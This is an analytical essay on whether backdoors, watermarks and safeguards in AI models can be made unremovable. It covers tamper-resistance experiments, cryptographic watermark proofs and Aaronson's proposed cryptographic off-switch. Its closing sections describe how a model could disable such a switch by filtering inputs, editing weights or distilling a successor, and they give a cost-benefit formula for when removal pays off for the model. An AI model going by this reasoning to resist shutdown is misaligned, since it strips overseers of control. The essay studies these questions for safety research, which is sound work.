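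The right definition depends on what the planter wants. Snoogle needs the bank's whole system to approve a triggered application, so a filter in front of the classifier defeats the backdoor just as well as an edit to the weights. An owner who can get hold of a stolen file needs the mark to survive only in the weights. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) define removal broadly for text watermarks in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. Their remover may change the model's inputs, weights and architecture, but doesn't have the key. She succeeds if the resulting word probabilities are close to those of the unmarked model.

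A similar question arises for parts the planter has added. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a module that resists harmful fine-tuning, and its main tests assume that attackers don't remove it. An appendix explores merging the module with the next part of the network, so that deleting it would disrupt the model's ordinary work.

### Measuring the cost of undoing a safeguard

Researchers already measure something close to t and d when they test whether safeguards in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, resist tampering. In these tests, the developer corresponds to the planter, the safeguard to the backdoor, and the attacker to the remover. The attacker has an advantage over someone trying to remove a secret backdoor, because she can check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

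Hossain and colleagues tested 21 language models against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each model-attack pair. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (fully helpful). Within the 10% limit on lost ability, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74, including models with special defences. The model protected by TAR did slightly better than the others, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version. This is why the planter in the removal game must start with a good model.

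Testing a safeguard with a fixed amount of training can make it look stronger than it is. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training, which gives a curve instead of a single pass or fail. All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

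The price in lost ability varied widely:

| Defence and model, at the highest learning rate | Harmfulness before and after | General ability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.01 → 0.39 | 45% → 54% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.03 → 0.52 | 57% → 50% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.36, ending at 0.24 | 46% → 26% |

The attack on Vaccine slightly improved the model instead of damaging it. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, but the model lost only about 13% of its score. If a successful attack may lower the score by at most 10%, CTRAP held in this run, but it failed if the limit is 15%. VAA came closest to Aaronson's criterion, since the attacker got a somewhat more harmful model that had lost almost half its score. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defence had already lowered the model's score before the attack, to 43% compared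 with 66% for the undefended model.

The budgets in these experiments are tiny compared with what it would take to train a new model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed texts on hazardous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text. That was more than ten times better than earlier safeguards, but the attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, which used 550 billion tokens.

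In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged even this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They define resistance as the number of training updates that the fastest attack in a stated family needs, and this measure can be combined with a limit on lost ability. Their definition is very close to the removal game, with the family of attacks as R and the number of updates as t.

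They then began the attack with a step that takes little compute. A language model compares words by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the weights for the queries by 8 and dividing those for the keys by 8 leaves every product unchanged, so the model gives the same answers, but it changes how the model responds to training. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly without this step and 69.3% with it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one by rescaling it the other way.

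Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's resistance was an artefact of how its weights were scaled, but their figures support only the weaker claim that scaling explains part of it. On questions left out of the training, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. They ran only three attacks per setting, each far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original tests. Still, one pass over some of the weights, with no extra data or training, closed more than half of the gap. An estimate of t can be far too high if R leaves out such steps.

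## Which relaxed definitions can cryptography already meet?

Only a proof can establish that removing a backdoor must be hard. The closest existing proofs are about watermarks, secret marks that an owner plants in a program or model to recognise copies of it later.

A watermark is much like a backdoor. Its owner holds a secret key, the marked program works normally for everyone else, and anyone trying to remove the mark wants a program that works equally well without it. Some watermarks are backdoors, such as the one Adi and colleagues tied to a secret set of pictures.

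But a mark only has to be readable. An owner can study a suspected copy on her own computer for as long as she likes, whereas Snoogle's backdoor has to change a decision in a system that the bank controls. A mark can also sit at a single input or be spread thinly over everything a model writes, whereas the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues define has to produce a strong effect close to any input the planter chooses. A proof that a mark is unremovable therefore doesn't by itself give an unremovable backdoor, but it does show what a proof for backdoors would need.

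### Obfuscation erases marks that change nothing

The least noticeable mark would not change a program's function at all. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied such marks in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001). In their schemes, one keyed procedure writes a message into a program and another extracts it. Unmarked programs must almost never appear to contain a message.

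Their first definition requires that the marked program help a remover no more than query access to the original would. They prove that no scheme can meet this definition if one-way functions exist. Their proof constructs unusual programs whose original code anyone can recover from any other program that computes the same function. A remover can therefore use the marked program to recover the unmarked original, however the owner hid the message.

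They then weaken the requirement as far as they can, so that each removal method only has to fail now and then on at least one program. Even this is impossible if efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, because a remover can simply obfuscate the marked program. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the original program and pad it with useless instructions until it is as long as the marked one. The two now have equal size and compute the same function.
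2. Obfuscate both. No efficient test can determine which obfuscated program came from which.
3. The owner's extraction procedure is itself an efficient test. It almost never finds a message in the obfuscated original, which never had one, so it must almost never find one in the obfuscated marked program either.

The remover never needs to see the original, which appears only in the proof.

An owner could mark a language model in this way by rescaling its queries and keys, which changes the weights but none of the answers. A remover could erase that mark without obfuscation by randomly rescaling the queries and keys again. The general argument shows that even a more sophisticated mark can't be provably safe from removal if it leaves every answer unchanged, though obfuscation is still too slow in practice to erase such a mark from a large model.

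Barak and colleagues point out that the argument fails if the mark may change the function slightly. The owner could alter the program's output at one random input and use an obfuscator to hide the change. The original and marked programs would then compute different functions, so the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation would no longer apply, and obfuscation would protect the mark instead of erasing it. Every backdoor also changes the function, so obfuscating a backdoored model doesn't remove the backdoor.

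### A mark at one secret input

Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues turned this idea into a proven scheme in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2016). The scheme marks certain pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

This definition of unremovability lets the remover use any efficient method, including rewriting the program completely. She receives the marked program and can request marked versions of other programs. She wins if she produces a program that behaves very similarly to the marked one but in which the owner's check finds no mark. The mark is unremovable if every efficient remover has only a negligible chance of winning.

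The owner marks a function as follows:

1. She keeps a secret list of inputs and runs the function on each of them.
2. From the results, she computes one more input, x\*, and a random-looking output, y\*.
3. She releases a program that computes the function correctly everywhere except at x\*, where it outputs y\*.

To check a suspected copy, she runs it on the secret list, recomputes x\* and y\*, and sees whether the copy outputs y\* at x\*. Each function gets its own x\*, so she doesn't need to keep a record for each program.

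To erase the mark, the remover has to change the program's output at x\* or at an input on the secret list. Suppose the list has 128 inputs, and these and x\* all look random to her. If she changes the program's output on one input in a million, the chance that she changes it on any of these 129 is at most about 0.013%. To have an even chance, she would have to change the output on at least 0.39% of all inputs, and the result would no longer be a faithful copy.

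This works only if she cannot find x\* by reading the program, so Cohen and colleagues obfuscate it. The output y\* must not stand out either, or she could wrap the program in code that returns an error whenever y\* appears. Aaronson's wrapper blocks a shutdown command this way, but the method fails here because y\* looks like every other output.

The remover's remaining option is to query the marked program as often as time allows and train a new program on the answers. For most functions this would work, and the copy would have no mark because the queries would almost certainly miss x\*. But nobody can learn a pseudorandom function from its outputs, so the remover has to reuse the code that contains the mark. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no scheme can mark a class of functions that can be learned efficiently.

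### Replacing obfuscation with lattices

Later schemes rely on lattice problems instead of obfuscation. The first keeps the secret list but punctures the function's key at x\*, as in Christiano and colleagues' proof. The owner can't choose the output at x\*, but she can ensure it belongs to a hidden set.

Each output in this scheme is a list of numbers, and the lists in the hidden set all lie close to a secret line. The owner has a test vector nearly perpendicular to this line. Multiplying a list from the hidden set by this vector gives a result close to zero, while the result for any other output looks random. Without the vector, nobody can efficiently distinguish lists in the set from other outputs. The proof assumes that learning with errors and a related lattice problem remain hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

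The mark can also carry a message, such as the name of the customer who received the program. To store 64 bits, the owner derives 64 pairs of inputs and punctures one input in each pair. Her choice in each pair encodes one bit.

Avoiding obfuscation had a cost. Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, explain that the first lattice scheme offers weaker security, and they design one that is secure even if the remover can ask the owner to check programs for her. Such questions would defeat a simple version of the scheme:

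- The remover treats inputs as numbers and makes a copy that gives wrong outputs on all inputs below some cutoff.
- She asks whether the copy is still marked. If it is, she raises the cutoff, and if not, she lowers it.
- With 128-bit inputs, about 128 questions are enough to locate one special input exactly. Changing the output at that input alone then erases the mark.

Kim and Wu also obtain stronger security from lattice problems in *Watermarking PRFs from Lattices*. These schemes still apply only to cryptographic functions. Liu and Zhandry (2024) write in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* that provably secure marks seemed limited to programs for tasks such as computing pseudorandom functions, signing messages and decrypting messages.

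### Marking a language model through its biases

Christ and colleagues spread their mark for language models over the whole vocabulary. A language model writes one token at a time. Its last layer gives every possible token a score, and the probability of choosing a token is proportional to e raised to its score. Part of the score depends on the preceding text, and the rest is a fixed number called the token's bias.

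For each bias, the owner draws a random number Δ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε and adds it to the bias. The list of these numbers is her key. With ε = 0.5, a token whose bias rises by one standard deviation becomes about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose bias stays the same.

If she has the suspected model's weights, she can check for the mark by subtracting the original biases from the suspected model's, multiplying each difference by the matching Δ and adding the products. If she has only text, she adds up the Δ of each distinct token in it. A marked model is more likely to produce tokens with a positive Δ, so its text tends to have a high total.

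If many tokens were equally likely before marking, each distinct token would add about ε² to the total on average. With ε = 0.5, a marked text of 100 distinct tokens would then total about 25. An unmarked text would total about 0, with a standard deviation of 5. Real text gives a weaker signal, because grammar or meaning often leaves only one plausible next token.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem about the weights compares how far the owner moved the biases with how far a remover must move them. Suppose the vocabulary has n tokens. The owner's changes have a total length of about ε√n, and the marked model scores about ε²n on the check. If the remover moves the biases by a further list of numbers u, the score becomes about

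ε²n + ⟨u, Δ⟩.

She wants the last term to be large and negative, but she doesn't know Δ. From her point of view, the term follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε|u|, where |u| is the length of her change.

With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.5, the owner moves the biases by about 112 in total, and the marked model scores 12,500. If a remover moves them equally far in a direction of her choice, the score typically changes by only about 56. Christ and colleagues prove that she must move the biases by about εn/√(log n) to have more than a negligible chance of erasing the mark. Ignoring constant factors, this is more than 50 times as far as the owner moved them.

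The proof doesn't rely on any cryptographic problem being hard. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the remover, because she lacks the information she needs. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption that, after seeing the marked biases, she still regards each original bias as equally likely to be higher or lower, with an uncertainty of ε.

This is realistic only if the original biases vary much more than the noise. If she knows that the original biases follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation ε, her best guess for each one is half the marked value. Halving every bias would halve the score and bring the model closer to the original. Many models have no output biases, and if the original is one of them, she can delete the added ones.

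Ordinary text could also give her the information she lacks. She could keep the rest of the model fixed and retrain only the biases, which is easy with gradient descent because the problem has no misleading local minima. If a token appeared 10,000 times in her text, she could estimate its best bias to within about 0.01, far less than the 0.5 the owner typically added. If her text resembled the original training data, this would largely remove the mark from common tokens. The attack would take much less computation than training a new model.

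The theorem also measures lost quality by how far the biases move, which can be misleading. Adding 100 to every bias leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. But in the example above, it moves the biases by about 22,400, which counts as a severe loss of quality under the theorem. The weight check also fails to detect the mark, because it accepts only models whose biases are close to the marked ones. An owner could fix this by subtracting the average bias before checking.

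For marks in text, a further theorem says that the check succeeds with overwhelming probability, even after the remover has changed the biases. It requires that:

- the text contains enough distinct tokens;
- for a fixed share of them, the model was choosing between several about equally likely tokens;
- at those points, the original model gives these tokens probabilities that are not much lower.

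The proof covers only attackers who try to remove the mark by changing the last layer's biases alone. Christ and colleagues suggest that someone who removed the mark in another way could use the resulting model to learn bias changes that also remove it, but they leave a formal proof to future work. Changing the biases has the same effect in every context, whereas the effect of changing earlier layers can depend on the preceding text, so it is not obvious that bias changes can replace changes to earlier layers.

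### The experiments on OPT

Christ and colleagues tested the mark on two open language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, which have 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. The researchers set the text check to allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of unmarked texts. With ε of at least 0.5, the check recognised at least 80% of the smaller model's marked responses that had 20 or more distinct tokens.

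Another language model, Mistral-7B Instruct, graded the quality of the responses out of 100. Unmarked responses averaged 59.9, and the researchers report similar quality for marked ones.

To simulate removal, they added new random noise to the larger model's biases:

| Noise, relative to the owner's | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal | Detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6 |
| Twice as large | At ε = 1, quality fell to zero and detection was still at least 50% |
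| Five times as large | Quality was close to zero for ε of at least 0.6 |

Detection fell partly because the damaged models repeated themselves. Many of their responses had too few distinct tokens for the check to work.

These results agree with the theorem, but random noise is a weak attack. It doesn't tend to point away from the mark, so it mostly damages the model. The other attack they tested, which replaces random tokens in the finished text, also uses no knowledge of good writing. Neither attack tests what a remover could achieve by training the model.

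The guarantee is also weak for short texts. Christ and colleagues calculate that with ε = 0.3, the bound on missed detections becomes meaningful only at about 125 distinct tokens, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and paraphrasing

*OpenStamp*, published in August 2026, tested the same mark in ways closer to what users do with a model. It calls the mark "Unremovable" and compares it with its own mark, which favours different tokens in different contexts. The tests used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with ε = 0.8. The table shows how often the text check recognised Christ and colleagues' mark, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on unmarked texts.

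| Test | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, checked on news text | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, checked on answers to instructions | 70.7% | 58.9% |
| Another model paraphrases the text | 72.4% | 71.5% |

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, had almost no effect, probably because the rounding errors are small compared with the owner's changes to the biases.

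To test instruction fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models for one pass over Alpaca, the instruction dataset that De Muri and colleagues used for distillation. The mark remained strong when the models continued news articles but was much weaker when they answered instructions, so an owner who tested only news text would have overestimated how well it survived. Even in those answers, it was easier to detect than any of the three other marks tested, including *OpenStamp*'s own.

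The fine-tuning on public web text used about 60 million tokens to simulate a remover who deliberately trains the mark away. It weakened every mark, but *OpenStamp*'s own remained the easiest to detect. The training added small adjustments to the model's weight matrices, including the output layer's. Such adjustments usually leave biases unchanged, so the planted biases were probably still there while the rest of the network learned to offset them. If so, the owner could still recognise the model from its weights after the mark had faded from its text. The theorem about text does not cover this attack because the remover changes weights other than the biases.

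Another weakness is that the mark favours the same tokens in every context. *OpenStamp* notes that others have reverse-engineered similar marks. Someone who knows how often each token appears in ordinary text could look for tokens that a marked model uses too often or too rarely.

Replacing the whole output layer was less successful. The researchers reset the layer's weights in a marked model and retrained only that layer on 800 million tokens. The retrained model's text had a perplexity of 351.7, compared with 15.1 for the marked model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable another model finds the text, and lower values are usually better. A different step size might have restored the layer faster, as it did in the attack on TAR. But someone removing Christ and colleagues' mark could keep the matrix and replace only the biases.

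### What carries over to backdoors

The table describes the proven results in the terms of the removal game. Each of them meets a relaxed definition, though for a watermark.

| Mark | Operations the remover may use | Budget | What she lacks | Largest loss she may cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Any | Any efficient computation | A source of the function other than marked programs | Wrong outputs on a small share of inputs |
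| Christ and colleagues, checked in the weights | Changes to the output biases | Unlimited | Knowledge of the original biases beyond what the marked ones reveal | A limited change in the biases |
| Christ and colleagues, checked in text | Changes to the output biases | Unlimited | The same | Limited changes in the probabilities of enough tokens |

The definition for pseudorandom functions comes closest to what a planter would want, because it covers every method of removal, including wrappers. But its proof requires a function that nobody can learn from its outputs, and distillation can copy a language model's abilities without copying the trigger. A planter could still hope for a definition that limits the budget for removal or the loss of quality it may cause, but no existing proof establishes how large either limit could be.

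Language models and loan classifiers also tolerate small changes to their inputs, which is why rewording or rounding can disable a trigger. But changing even one bit of a pseudorandom function's input gives an unrelated output, so a remover who altered the inputs to avoid x\* would ruin the function. She also could not filter the outputs, as she could with a language model that had a recognisable planted answer.

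A planted answer at one fixed input, x\*, would make a poor backdoor, even for a function that nobody can learn. Using the backdoor on a system that the remover controls would reveal x\*, and the remover could then correct the output there. An owner doesn't have this problem with her mark, because she can check it in private. A signature backdoor accepts many different triggers, so blocking one that has been used doesn't stop the next.

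Christ and colleagues' mark has no trigger, but its proof suggests how a backdoor might resist blind edits. If the backdoor depends on a secret direction among many thousands, a remover who changes the weights at random will damage the model long before she moves them far enough along that direction to remove the backdoor. Training on good data, however, gives the remover information about which changes improve the model. A proof for backdoors would have to show why that information doesn't help her.

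Obfuscation might also bind the trigger check to the model's useful computation, so that nobody could remove one without destroying the other. Goldwasser and colleagues' remark about obfuscation points to this possibility, but it hasn't been proved. Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't rule out building a useful program without the trigger, and a remover can still distil the obfuscated model.

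A planter could try to prevent distillation by making part of the model's task unlearnable. For example, the model could use a pseudorandom function to compute a code from each answer and attach it, and other systems could reject answers without a valid code. A student model could imitate the answers but not the codes. Nobody has proved that this would make a backdoor unremovable, and it would protect the backdoor only while those systems required the codes. Even then, a remover could reword each prompt with a filter before it reached the obfuscated model. This could destroy a trigger hidden in the wording, and the model would still attach valid codes to its answers.

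## Could a model remove a secret off-switch from itself?

If a backdoor serves as a secret off-switch, the model that contains it might try to remove it. This is a well-known problem with ordinary off-switches. A system that pursues a goal can work out that it won't reach the goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere.

In November 2022, Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then spending a year at OpenAI, suggested a cryptographic off-switch as a way around this in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He proposed that developers deliberately plant one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors in a model. When given a strange input known only to humans, the model would turn itself off or enter a mode in which people could control it. Some people had taken these backdoors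 as bad news, because they limit what anyone can learn by inspecting a network.

He argued that this should hold even if the model suspected the backdoor and could rewrite its own weights. The model would not know how to remove the backdoor without recreating itself from scratch, and it might then lose behaviour it wanted to keep but didn't know how to reproduce. The theorem he drew on doesn't establish this, because it concerns detection, not removal.

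Aaronson soon qualified the argument. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), he said that the model might face a hard cryptographic problem, but he also mentioned the wrapper and the successor as ways to avoid it. He said the backdoor must not be "surgically removable" and asked how anyone could formalise that. That October he lectured at Stanford on putting cryptographic functions inside or on top of AI models (Aaronson, 2023, *Neurocryptography*). In an October 2025 talk, he presented the definition of "unremovable" as an open research problem, using the example of a model that shuts down when it receives the instruction ROSEBUD456.

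### What the switch needs

A working off-switch has four requirements:

- a trigger that the model can neither guess nor recognise;
- reliable activation when the right people use it, and at no other time;
- safe custody of the key;
- resistance to removal.

The model can be aware of the switch, but the trigger and the part of the network that responds to it must stay hidden, since a model that found that part could cut it out. Aaronson already assumes the model is suspicious, and he published the idea on his blog, so it may well be in the training data of a model trained on web text.

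Filan pointed out that an odd-looking trigger would be easy to block, because a filter could discard anything resembling a "weird barcode". Filan suggested using Aaronson's watermark for AI-written text as the trigger instead. The watermark uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key to give every run of five tokens a number r between 0 and 1. A text's score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − r)) over all its runs. Without the key, nobody can tell a high-scoring text from an ordinary one.

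Each run of ordinary text adds 1 to the score on average, so 400 runs score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the operator writes a message by choosing between two equally good tokens at every point, always picking the one with the higher r. The average then rises to 1.5 and the total to about 600. A switch that fired at scores above 550 would respond to about 99% of such messages, but to fewer than one in a billion ordinary texts.

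Aaronson worried that a model might find and remove the part of itself that computes the pseudorandom function. He also didn't know how to build the watermark into a model's weights, since his scheme works as a wrapper around the model. He concedes that having another AI paraphrase a text destroys the watermark, so the trigger would never reach a model that had all its incoming messages reworded.

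A signature would have a different weakness, because a model that found the signature check in its weights could run it on every incoming message and discard any that passed. The developer would have to obfuscate the check to prevent this.

Aaronson told Filan that the planted response should also be something the model might have done anyway, because otherwise a wrapper could block it. A model that never has a reason to shut down can safely block every shutdown command. Blocking pauses to ask for instructions would be harder if the model sometimes needs them for its own purposes.

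The off-switch also works only if the trigger reaches the model. An escaped copy must read it in an email, on a web page or through some other channel that it has left open, whereas cutting the power to a computer works whatever the software does.

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to the trial on existing models that Aaronson hoped to see. They trained four open language models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to respond to useful triggers. One trigger was a marker in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that made the model refuse harmful requests. They report that the triggers worked reliably and resisted tampering without harming ordinary performance. But these triggers are readable text, and the models learned them from examples. According to Kaneko's theorem, a trigger rule learned from examples cannot have cryptographic protection. Making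 a model refuse harmful requests is also a much easier test than stopping one that is trying to keep running.

Having several keys makes an off-switch more dependable in an emergency but also easier to misuse at other times. Aaronson imagines a story in which machines have taken over and humans have hidden seven keys, any one of which would stop them. If each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of losing their key to the machines, the chance of losing all seven is less than one in a billion. But the chance of losing at least one is about 30%, and a thief with one key could shut down a model that was working properly.

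### What the model would need to remove it

A model that only answers questions can't remove an off-switch from itself, because its weights are in files on the operator's computers and writing text doesn't give it access to them. The table shows what a model would need for each kind of removal.

| Route | Access to its own weights | Data | Computing power | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs or outputs | None | Little or none | Little | Control of the program that carries messages to and from the model |
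| Cutting out the switch | Reading and changing them | Little | Little | A way to run the edited version |
| Further training | Changing them | Some | Moderate | Training software |
| Training a new model on its own answers | None, if it can query itself | Many ordinary inputs | A training run | Training software and somewhere to run the new model |
| Building a successor from scratch | None | A full training set | A full training run | The same, plus the expertise to design it |

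Undetectability mainly makes it hard for the model to cut out the switch, because the model can't find what to cut. Filtering, the easiest way around the switch, doesn't involve the weights, so an operator who guards only the weights won't prevent it.

An operator who still controls the weights, the computers and the surrounding software can usually turn the model off in the ordinary way. The secret switch matters most after she has lost that control, which is also when the model is most likely to have the access it needs to remove the switch. The switch is more likely to survive in a stolen model, because the thief may lack the data, money or skill to replace the weights.

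The last two routes need skilled work as well as computing power, and AI agents are getting better at that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

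Suppose a rebuild needed ten of the longer tasks in a row, with independent chances of success and no second attempts. An agent would have completed all ten about once in 700 million tries in March and once in 36,000 in October. A real rebuild would involve far more than ten tasks, and agents can correct their mistakes, so this is not a forecast. But it shows how quickly the labour needed for a long project can fall, so a developer can't assume that a switch that takes a lot of work to remove today will still take a lot next year.

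The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". Even if better agents reduced the labour cost, training would still require computing power. In 2023, Aaronson put the electricity for training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

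### When would removal be worth it?

Even if a model could remove its switch, it might decide that the cost was too high. Let p be the chance that people will use the switch, s the chance that an attempt at removal works, and V the value, judged by the model's own goals, of everything it would lose by being shut down. Let L be the expected value of the abilities it would lose by removing the switch. The model has no reason to remove the switch if

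p · s · V < L.

For example, if p is 10% and s is 50%, the expected gain from removal is 5% of V. A model that would lose more than that in ability should keep the switch. But if the model is planning something that would make people want to use the key, p might be 90%. If s is also 90%, the gain is 81% of V, and removal could be worthwhile even if the model lost most of its abilities. The threat of losing ability therefore deters removal least when people are most likely to need the switch.

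The condition also assumes that L is large, which nobody has proved for any off-switch. A wrapper might barely reduce the model's abilities. If removal did damage the model, it could retrain itself to recover some of the lost skills. It could also work on a copy and keep the original in case the attempt failed. Only the loss of abilities that serve the model's goals would be a reason for it not to try.

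A model might lose more than ability by creating a successor, because the successor might not share its goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI system has the same reasons to fear a more capable system as humans do. Salib, a law professor, notes that "fear" can be a metaphor, since the argument only needs the system to act as if it had goals.

Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on, and resists when the creator tries to stop it. Copying the creator's goal into the new AI may not help, because the two would compete for resources if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself. The creator could avoid this by having both systems pursue one shared goal, or by modifying itself instead of building a second system. But a modified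 system could still drift towards new goals, and Salib points out that it would then aim to keep them.

If d is the chance that the successor pursues goals worthless to the original, the condition becomes roughly

p · s · V < L + d · V.

In the first example, a d of 10% would deter removal even if the successor kept every ability, because the model would risk 10% of V to gain 5%. In the second, the same d would make little difference.

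Salib argues that the outcome depends on which of three abilities an AI acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, or aligning that successor. By the same reasoning, the danger would deter a model from removing its off-switch only if the model recognised the danger but couldn't align its successor. Salib expects AI systems of roughly human ability to be in this position, because humans understand the danger but haven't solved alignment.

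His argument is weaker for removing a switch than for self-improvement, because it concerns successors that are more capable than the original, while a model escaping its switch needs only one that is about as good. If the model trains the successor on its own answers, the successor may pick up much of its behaviour, possibly including whatever goals guide it. Aaronson told Filan only that a model that built a replacement would have "a non-trivial job" in aligning it.

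### Coercion, escape and rival models

In the discussion below Aaronson's 2025 talk, a reader named Danylo Yakymenko objected that a hidden off-switch is "AI coercion" and not alignment. He thought developers should train AI to behave honestly and consistently, and that the only honest reason for such a switch was to disable a stolen model. Aaronson replied that people want emergency shutdown procedures for any dangerous technology, such as a nuclear reactor. His reply explains why a switch would be useful, but it doesn't answer the moral objection if AI systems, unlike reactors, have interests. A developer could also do both, training a model to be honest and keeping a switch in case the training failed.

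Yakymenko also argued that a model capable of becoming independent of humans could trivially disable any backdoor. Aaronson accepted that a lasting switch may be impossible as AI becomes arbitrarily intelligent, and said he would love to see a theorem explaining why. In 2022 he had answered the broader objection that the AI will always be smarter than the safety measure. He said this objection would rule out every possible safety measure, so researchers should concentrate on futures in which AI improves gradually and the first AI that tries to kill everyone is inept at it.

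That is advice about where to direct research, and gives no reason to think a switch would keep working. Cryptography answers part of the objection more specifically. If the underlying problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, greater intelligence won't let a model forge a signature or find a well-hidden trigger with any feasible amount of computation. But greater intelligence might well help the model filter its inputs or train a successor, and no hardness assumption is known to prevent either.

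Another reader asked what would stop other people from training models without such safeguards. Aaronson calls this the "Fundamental Obvious Difficulty of AI Alignment". He answered that only three or four companies were building the most advanced models, so it might be possible to get them all to adopt basic safety measures, by law if necessary. He added that US politics had since set this goal back. He had told Filan in 2023 that relying on a few leading companies was only a temporary solution. He recalled that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E refused to draw certain things, but within two or three months people could use Stable Diffusion, a rival without those restrictions.

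A switch in one company's model could still stop that model, whatever its competitors did. But good public models without switches would make the switch easier to remove. The model could make a successor by training one of them on its own answers, which would take much less data and computing power than building one from scratch.
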